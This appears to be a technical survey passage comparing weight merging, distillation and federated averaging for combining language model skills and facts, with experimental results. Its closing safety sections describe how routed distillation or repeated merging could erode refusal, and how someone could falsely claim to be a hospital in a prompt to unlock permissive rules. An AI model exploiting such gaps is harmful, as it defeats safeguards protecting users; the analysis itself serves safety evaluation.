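Cohere tried SLERP and task vectors but found no significant improvement over weighted averaging. It chose the weights manually, by trial and error. Giving an expert more weight usually improved performance in its own field, but the harm to other fields was hard to predict. To find experts that harmed others, Cohere left each one out of the merge in turn. It also gave every expert some training data from the other fields, and concluded that keeping the experts consistent mattered more than making each as strong as possible. Developers who train the parent models themselves can use this approach to reduce interference.

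Weight merging is still used. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a corporate model made by training three experts separately with reinforcement learning and merging them with SLERP in two steps. The merge sometimes broke the format of tool calls, so the developers tried a short round of fine-tuning afterwards.

The two approaches can also be combined. Wang and colleagues report that Rio 3.5, a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government, was made by merging two existing models and then training the result by on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a merge of text and image specialists closed 67% of the gap between the base model and its teachers before any distillation. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), Kim, Jang and colleagues start from an equal merge and add more of a specialist's task vector during distillation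 if its skill lags. They warn that a merge's initial test scores don't reliably predict how good a starting point it will be.

*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) likewise begins with a merge, then distils on questions that the specialists can answer but the student can't. With six specialists in text and images, the student recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. Starting from a merge saves some of the training, but the student still needs distillation.

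### What distillation needs that merging doesn't

Distillation needs prompts from each teacher's field. ACLArena used only 3,000 per field, but someone who has downloaded a specialist medical model may have no realistic medical prompts. On-policy distillation of agents also needs working environments, because the student has to carry out its own actions.

The teachers must be available too. For fine-tuning, their written answers are enough. On-policy distillation needs the probabilities they assign to the student's tokens and, in its usual form, a vocabulary shared with the student. Running very large teachers for this is a serious engineering problem. Solar Open 2's twelve teachers have 250 billion parameters each, so its developers keep copies in ordinary memory and load one at a time onto the graphics processors.

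Merging and distillation differ most in compute. For Qwen3-8B and the mixed skills, Xie and colleagues used 383 GPU-hours for on-policy distillation and 26 for fine-tuning, not counting the generation of the teachers' answers. Calculating a merge took minutes on an ordinary processor. Testing candidate merges still requires GPUs, and Cohere, which tracked 500 measures, found that evaluation was the main bottleneck.

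Distillation can transfer skills between models of different sizes, which ordinary merging can't. Xie and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter agents to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the teachers' gains but lowered scores on other tests by 14.8 points, while on-policy distillation recovered 73.3% and lowered those scores by 3.3 points.

### Where safety training goes

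Developers put safety training at different points in these pipelines. Cohere includes a safety expert in both merges, but the weights must add up to 1, so giving the other experts more weight leaves less for safety. Cohere reports that the polishing stage, which trains the model further after the merges, had the biggest effect on its ability to respond safely and helpfully, even though the merges already included a safety expert.

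The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety as part of an alignment expert, one of two teachers for the final model. According to Wang and colleagues, MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on safety only after the specialist skills were in place, in a light round of reinforcement learning that also covered unnecessary refusals and style. ACLArena's formal description of sequential training also ends with a safety stage, but its experiments omit that stage and start from a raw model, so they can't show how consolidation affects refusal.

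Multi-teacher distillation pipelines commonly send each prompt to a single teacher according to its field, so a safety teacher may not supervise every harmful request. If a request for malware is classed as coding, the student learns the coding teacher's response, even if that teacher has stopped refusing such requests. If the prompts include no harmful requests, the distillation objective doesn't directly protect refusal. Routed adapters have a similar problem, because the agent's refusals depend on which adapter is active, so each adapter would need its own safety test.

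## Merging copies that learned different facts or rules

Copies of one model in separate deployments may do the same kind of work but learn different facts. For example, two hospitals might each teach a copy about their own staff and procedures, then want a single model with both sets of knowledge. Merging combines such knowledge poorly when the copies have learned similar-looking material, but does better when the material differs or the copies continue training after each merge.

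### Two copies with different facts

In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught copies of Qwen3-1.7B the biographies of invented people, giving each copy a different set. The test questions were about a person's city, occupation or employer. A model that has learned the possible answers but not which answer belongs to which person scores about 6.5%.

The copies started from a compressed model file, which stores each weight as one of 16 levels, multiplied by a scale that a block of weights shares. Each level has a range of values that round to it, called a cell. Unusually, training could move a weight only within its cell, so rounding the updated weights gives back the original file. The average of two values in a cell also lies in the cell, but their sum may not, so the researchers clamped any sum that fell outside the cell back into it.

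The table shows perplexity on LAMBADA, a set of texts not used in the training, to indicate damage to general language ability. Lower is better, and the untouched model has a perplexity of about 28.5.

| Copies and merge | Own facts before merging (%) | All facts after merging (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, trained on all the facts | 55.8 | 56.1 | 39.4 |
| Two, averaged | 56.4 | 24.9 | 35.1 |
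| Two, summed and clamped | 56.4 | 30.6 | 73.7 |
| Two, changing separate layers, summed | 37.0 | 19.2 | 76.6 |
| Four, averaged | 57.3 | 13.9 | 32.1 |
| Four, summed and clamped | 57.3 | 16.0 | 206.3 |
| Four, changing separate layers, summed | 25.0 | 5.3 | 213.6 |

The model had room for all the facts, since one copy trained on everything recalled 56.1% of them. Averaging two copies produced a model that recalled less than half as many. Summing them gave slightly better recall but did far more general damage, and about a fifth of the weights needed clamping. The averaged models had lower perplexity than the single copy, probably because averaging shrinks every change and so moves the model back towards the original.

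In a second run, averaging scored 26.3% and the clamped sum 32.7%, so differences of a point or two mean little. TIES scored 22.4% and DARE 29.1%. The highest-scoring rule, at 33.3%, compared the copies' changes at each weight and kept the one that used more of the available room.

The most informative merges combined copies that had changed separate layers. No weight had been changed by both copies, so there were no sign conflicts and nothing to average. Even so, recall of the first copy's facts fell from 35% to 23% after merging, and recall of the second copy's facts fell from 39% to 15%.

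To find out why, Liu and colleagues added one copy's changes at a time to the original model and measured how much its predictions shifted. With four copies, the changes shifted predictions almost as much on the other copies' prompts (5.1 nats of KL divergence) as on the copy's own (5.7). All the biographies used the same sentence templates, and the templates triggered each copy's changes as well as the names did. This is a failure of weight disentanglement, which rules that settle conflicts weight by weight don't directly address.

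### An illustration with two deployments

A made-up linear model shows how two learned rules can damage each other even though one model could hold both. It has a shared weight s, a weight a that is active only in deployment A, and a weight b active only in deployment B. Its output is s + a in deployment A and s + b in deployment B. One copy learns to output +1 in deployment A, and another learns to output −1 in deployment B.

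Gradient descent from zero divides each change equally between the two active weights:

| Model | s | a | b | Output in A | Output in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Copy B | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Sum of the changes | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Joint training | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Each copy stored half of its lesson in the shared weight, and those halves cancel when the copies are merged. The summed model therefore keeps half of each lesson, and averaging would keep a quarter. Joint training covers both deployments at once, so their updates to the shared weight cancel from the start and all of each lesson goes into a and b.

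A merge coefficient of 2 would also give the joint solution here. But if both deployments had taught +1, the plain sum would output 1.5, and the right coefficient would be 2/3. Real copies learn many things, some that agree and some that conflict, so no single coefficient is right for all of them.

Further training can fix both cases. Both deployments start from a copy of the summed model, each trains until its own output is right, and the two new changes are added to the summed model. Copy A now has an error of only 0.5 to correct, which it again splits equally, and the outputs after the second sum are +0.75 and −0.75. Every further round halves the remaining error. The error also halves each round when the lessons agree, but the output alternates between too high and too low.

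All of this assumes that the input shows which deployment it came from. If it doesn't, only s is active, and the model has to give the same output for both deployments, although A needs +1 and B needs −1. No setting of the weights satisfies both, so merging, joint training and distillation all fail. Suppose one shop accepts returns for 30 days and another for 14. A single model can learn both rules if the prompt names the shop, but not if the input is the same for both shops.

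### Federated averaging

Repeated training and merging is an established technique. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging so that phones could train a shared model while their users' data stayed on the devices. It works as follows:

1. A server sends the current model to the devices.
2. Each device trains its copy for a number of steps on its own data.
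3. The devices send back their updates, and the server averages them.
4. The server applies the average to the model and starts again from step 1.

Tao, Mason and colleagues (2024), in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning*, write round r for T devices as

θ_r = θ_(r−1) + (β/T) × Σ_t (θ_(t,r) − θ_(r−1)),

where θ_(t,r) is device t's model after local training and β scales the combined update. With only one round, this is task arithmetic with a merge coefficient of β/T. At the other extreme, if every device takes a single gradient step per round, averaging the steps is the same as a step of joint training. Federated averaging lies between a one-off merge and joint training, and the number of local steps determines where.

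McMahan and colleagues wanted more local steps because they reduce the number of exchanges between server and devices. Their method needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than a standard method that synchronises the devices at every step. But longer local training gives the copies more time to diverge.

The theory that Tao and colleagues apply shows what a single round costs. For convex losses, the upper limit on the merged model's excess loss includes the term

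H × B²,

where H limits how sharply the losses curve and B limits the distance from the starting model to the best joint model. More training on each device doesn't reduce this term, but R rounds divide it by R. A second term depends on how strongly the tasks pull in different directions at the best joint solution. In the two-deployment example, that pull is zero when the input reveals the deployment, because one model satisfies both lessons, and positive when it doesn't. Language models don't have convex losses, so the formula is a guide to the causes of error and not a forecast of its size.

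The average in step 3 also matters for stability. If four deployments in the linear example all teach +1, summing their changes gives an output of 2.5, and the error grows by half with every round. Averaging the changes instead reduces the error to three eighths of its previous size each round.

A single merge needs only the finished weights, whereas federated averaging needs every deployment to keep its data and continue training. This rules out federated averaging for models downloaded from a public hub, but an organisation that runs all the deployments could use it.

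### What repeated rounds recovered

Liu and colleagues tried the procedure on their biographies, using the same total amount of training as for a single merge but dividing it into three rounds. The table gives the share of all facts that the merged model recalled, with its perplexity in brackets. The single-merge results come from the second run.

| | Two copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|
| One merge, averaged | 26.3% (35.5) | 13.8% (32.1) |
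| One merge, best rule | 33.3% (53.8) | 18.4% (63.4) |
| Three rounds, averaged | 33.1% (33.8) | 28.0% (31.5) |

Three rounds doubled the recall of a single average when there were four copies. With two copies, three rounds did no better on recall than the best one-off rule but caused much less general damage. The two-copy model's recall rose from 8.0% after the first round to 26.7% after the second and 33.1% after the third.

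The paper reports that the rounds let copies with similar material keep 80% of their facts, but this is 80% of what the copies recalled just before the last merge, which was only 41.1% of the facts. One copy trained on all the facts learned 56.1% of them, and the merged model kept 59% of that amount.

Merging worked much better with real facts, when one copy learned the medical facts and the other learned the rest. Before merging, the copies recalled over 90% of the facts they had learned.

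| Merge of the two real-fact copies | Facts recalled (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 20.5 | 40.8 |
| TIES | 25.6 | 35.9 |
| Summed and clamped | 62.3 | 94.6 |
| Three rounds, averaged | 79.7 | 34.7 |
| Trained to leave other text alone, then summed | 86.6 | 29.6 |

Summing kept three times as many of the real facts as averaging did, but the two methods gave similar results for the biographies. When the copies were averaged, dilution therefore seems to have caused most of the harm to the real facts, and interference more of the harm to the biographies.

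The last row uses an idea similar to that of Ramesh and colleagues. While each copy learned its facts, an extra training term kept its predictions on ordinary encyclopaedia text close to the original model's. Each copy also used only half of every cell, so the sum always fitted. This reduced each copy's effect on the other's prompts about tenfold.

The same idea failed on the biographies. The extra term trained each copy to ignore the shared templates unless they contained one of its own names. The resulting changes were so small that after averaging or TIES, the merged model recalled only 6% to 7% of the facts. Copies trained for two departments of one company may have the same problem if all the documents follow the same form.

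Adding more copies also reduced recall of the real facts. The sum of four copies trained to leave other text alone recalled 50.7% of the facts, and the sum of eight recalled 2.4%. Of the four copies, the two with the most training text each kept 56% of their facts, while the two with the least kept 24% and 3%.

More frequent merging helped here. Without the extra training term, four copies reached 39.6% after three rounds and 77.7% after six shorter ones. With eight copies, one rule averaged 81.3% after three rounds, but at least one copy's facts had disappeared completely. An average can hide such a loss, so it helps to check each deployment separately when merging many of them.

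If updates that fit in their cells are summed only once, subtracting one copy's update removes its contribution exactly. After several rounds of merging, nobody can cleanly remove one deployment's contribution, because the later updates depend on the earlier merges.

### When the order of merging matters

Deployments rarely finish learning at the same moment. Suppose that someone averages copies A and B, then later averages the result with C:

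½ × (A + B)/2 + ½ × C = (A + B + 2C)/4

If models A and B are averaged first and the result is then averaged with C, C has twice the weight of A or B. If B and C are averaged first, A has the larger weight instead. Each new copy added this way gets half the total weight, so by the fifth copy the first one is down to a sixteenth.

When copies are merged one at a time by plain averaging, giving the nth copy a weight of 1/n keeps all the copies equally weighted. Methods such as TIES have no such easy fix, because the first merge discards changes that might have won the sign vote once a third copy was added.

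Gillespie (2026), in *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging*, tested 26 merging methods on small matrices for three properties that would let separate sites merge in any order and end up with the same model:

- Swapping two models makes no difference.
- Grouping makes no difference, so merging A and B first gives the same result as merging B and C first.
- Merging a model with itself changes nothing.

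None of the methods had all three properties. Only task arithmetic passed the grouping test, but it failed the last test because it counts an update again if the same update arrives twice. Some other methods passed the grouping test on parts of real language models, but Gillespie attributes this to errors too small for the test to detect.

The proposed solution is for sites to share lists of contributions instead of a merged model. Each site keeps every contribution it has received and identifies each one by a fingerprint of its contents, so that duplicates can be removed. When two sites communicate, they combine their lists. Each site then sorts its list by fingerprint and calculates the merge from scratch. In a simulation with 100 sites, all of them got exactly the same result, regardless of the order in which messages arrived.

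Merging the models in a fixed order gives every site the same result, but doesn't necessarily give each model equal weight. SLERP combines only two models at a time, so with equal blending the last of three in the sorted list still gets half the weight. For their results to match, sites also have to store all the contributions and run the calculation on matching hardware and software. The study tests whether sites produce the same model but doesn't measure how good that model is.

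### Merging each new model into a running total

Keeping every old model can become expensive. Phan, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging*, instead keep one running merge and add each new model to it. They show that a plain average is the best choice if every task's loss curves equally in all directions around its own solution. When it doesn't, they give more influence to the model whose task is more sensitive to a weight:

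θ_merged = [(1 − λ)F_old θ_old + λF_new θ_new] / [(1 − λ)F_old + λF_new]

Here F estimates how sharply a task's loss rises when the weight changes, and λ sets the new model's share. If the old tasks are nine times as sensitive to a weight as the new one, and λ is 0.5, the merged value lies a tenth of the way from the old value to the new. The estimates take almost no extra computation, because common training software already tracks the squared gradients they need.

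In the two-deployment example, this formula does better than averaging but doesn't recover the whole lesson. Deployment B isn't sensitive to a, so a keeps its full value of 0.5 instead of falling to 0.25. The shared weight still averages to zero, so the outputs are +0.5 and −0.5, as with the plain sum. A full matrix of curvatures would account for the way s and a can compensate for each other, and would recover both lessons, but for a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries.

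A fixed λ also brings back the order effect, since each new merge multiplies the influence of all earlier models by 1 − λ. The method also uses a linear form of fine-tuning and corrects the merged model's internal features. Its experiments use CLIP image classifiers, so it is uncertain how much would carry over to language models.

### Adapters trained on successive batches of experience

Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs*, tested merging on a language model whose task changes over time. The model has to name a suitable Hugging Face model for each user request. Its training data comes in four batches, ordered by date, and covers more than 2,000 models, most of which appear in only one batch.

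To test merging, the researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter for LLaMA2-7B on each batch, then merged the adapters with equal weights. TIES did best of the three merging methods they tried. The table compares TIES with other approaches, using results averaged over the four batches and three training runs. "Replay" means the model also sees some examples from earlier batches while it learns a new one.

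| Approach | Exact model named (%) | Right field (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters, merged with TIES | 7.6 | 28.6 |
| Search over model descriptions | 13.6 | 44.0 |
| One adapter, trained on each batch in turn | 28.0 | 64.3 |
| The same, with 10% replay | 39.1 | 75.9 |
| Joint training | 43.1 | 79.3 |

Merging did far worse than training one adapter on the batches in sequence, even though sequential training caused a lot of forgetting. Merging also did worse than a search engine with no training on the task.

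The task is unusually hard for merging. Each adapter learned to answer with names from its own period, and a request doesn't indicate which period's list applies, so the adapters may give different answers to similar requests. A name is also a precise sequence of tokens, and a blend of two names is usually not a name. Still, one model can learn much of the task through joint training. The adapters came from an old model and the researchers used equal weights, so better settings might narrow the gap, but it is large.

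Replay also greatly improved retention when Liu and colleagues taught one copy six sets of facts in sequence. The copy kept 84.8% of what it had first learned from the first set with replay, and 19.3% without it. Training on everything at once worked better still. In a comparison on 3,000 facts, a model trained that way recalled 61.2%, while one trained in sequence with replay recalled 31.0%. If an organisation can keep a sample of each deployment's data, training one model on the new material together with that sample looks like a better first attempt than merging separately trained adapters.

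### Refusal and conflicting rules

The experiments on merged facts, merge order and successive adapters measure recall, perplexity, image classification, the choice of the right model, or whether sites end up with identical weights. None of them measures refusal, and the default model in *In-Cell Learning* is a raw pretrained one with no safety training to lose.

Keeping each weight in its cell doesn't necessarily preserve a model's refusal behaviour either. Liu and colleagues point out that the file check passes whether the new facts are true or misleading, and that the updated model behaves differently from the released one. Developers therefore have to repeat their safety tests on the updated weights.

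Averaging dilutes facts that only one copy learned, but if all the copies have lost some refusal behaviour, the averaged model would keep that loss. Summing their changes would add the losses together, as in the earlier example of two specialists. Repeated merging could make the loss worse, because each round starts from a model whose refusal behaviour has already been weakened. An experiment could test this by starting from an aligned chat model and measuring refusal after every round.

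Some safety rules conflict in the same way as the return policies. A hospital may want its copy to answer detailed questions about lethal drug doses, while a school may want its copy to refuse them. A merged model can follow both rules only if it can tell which institution is using it. If a line in the prompt identifies the institution, anyone who can write that line can claim to be the hospital.
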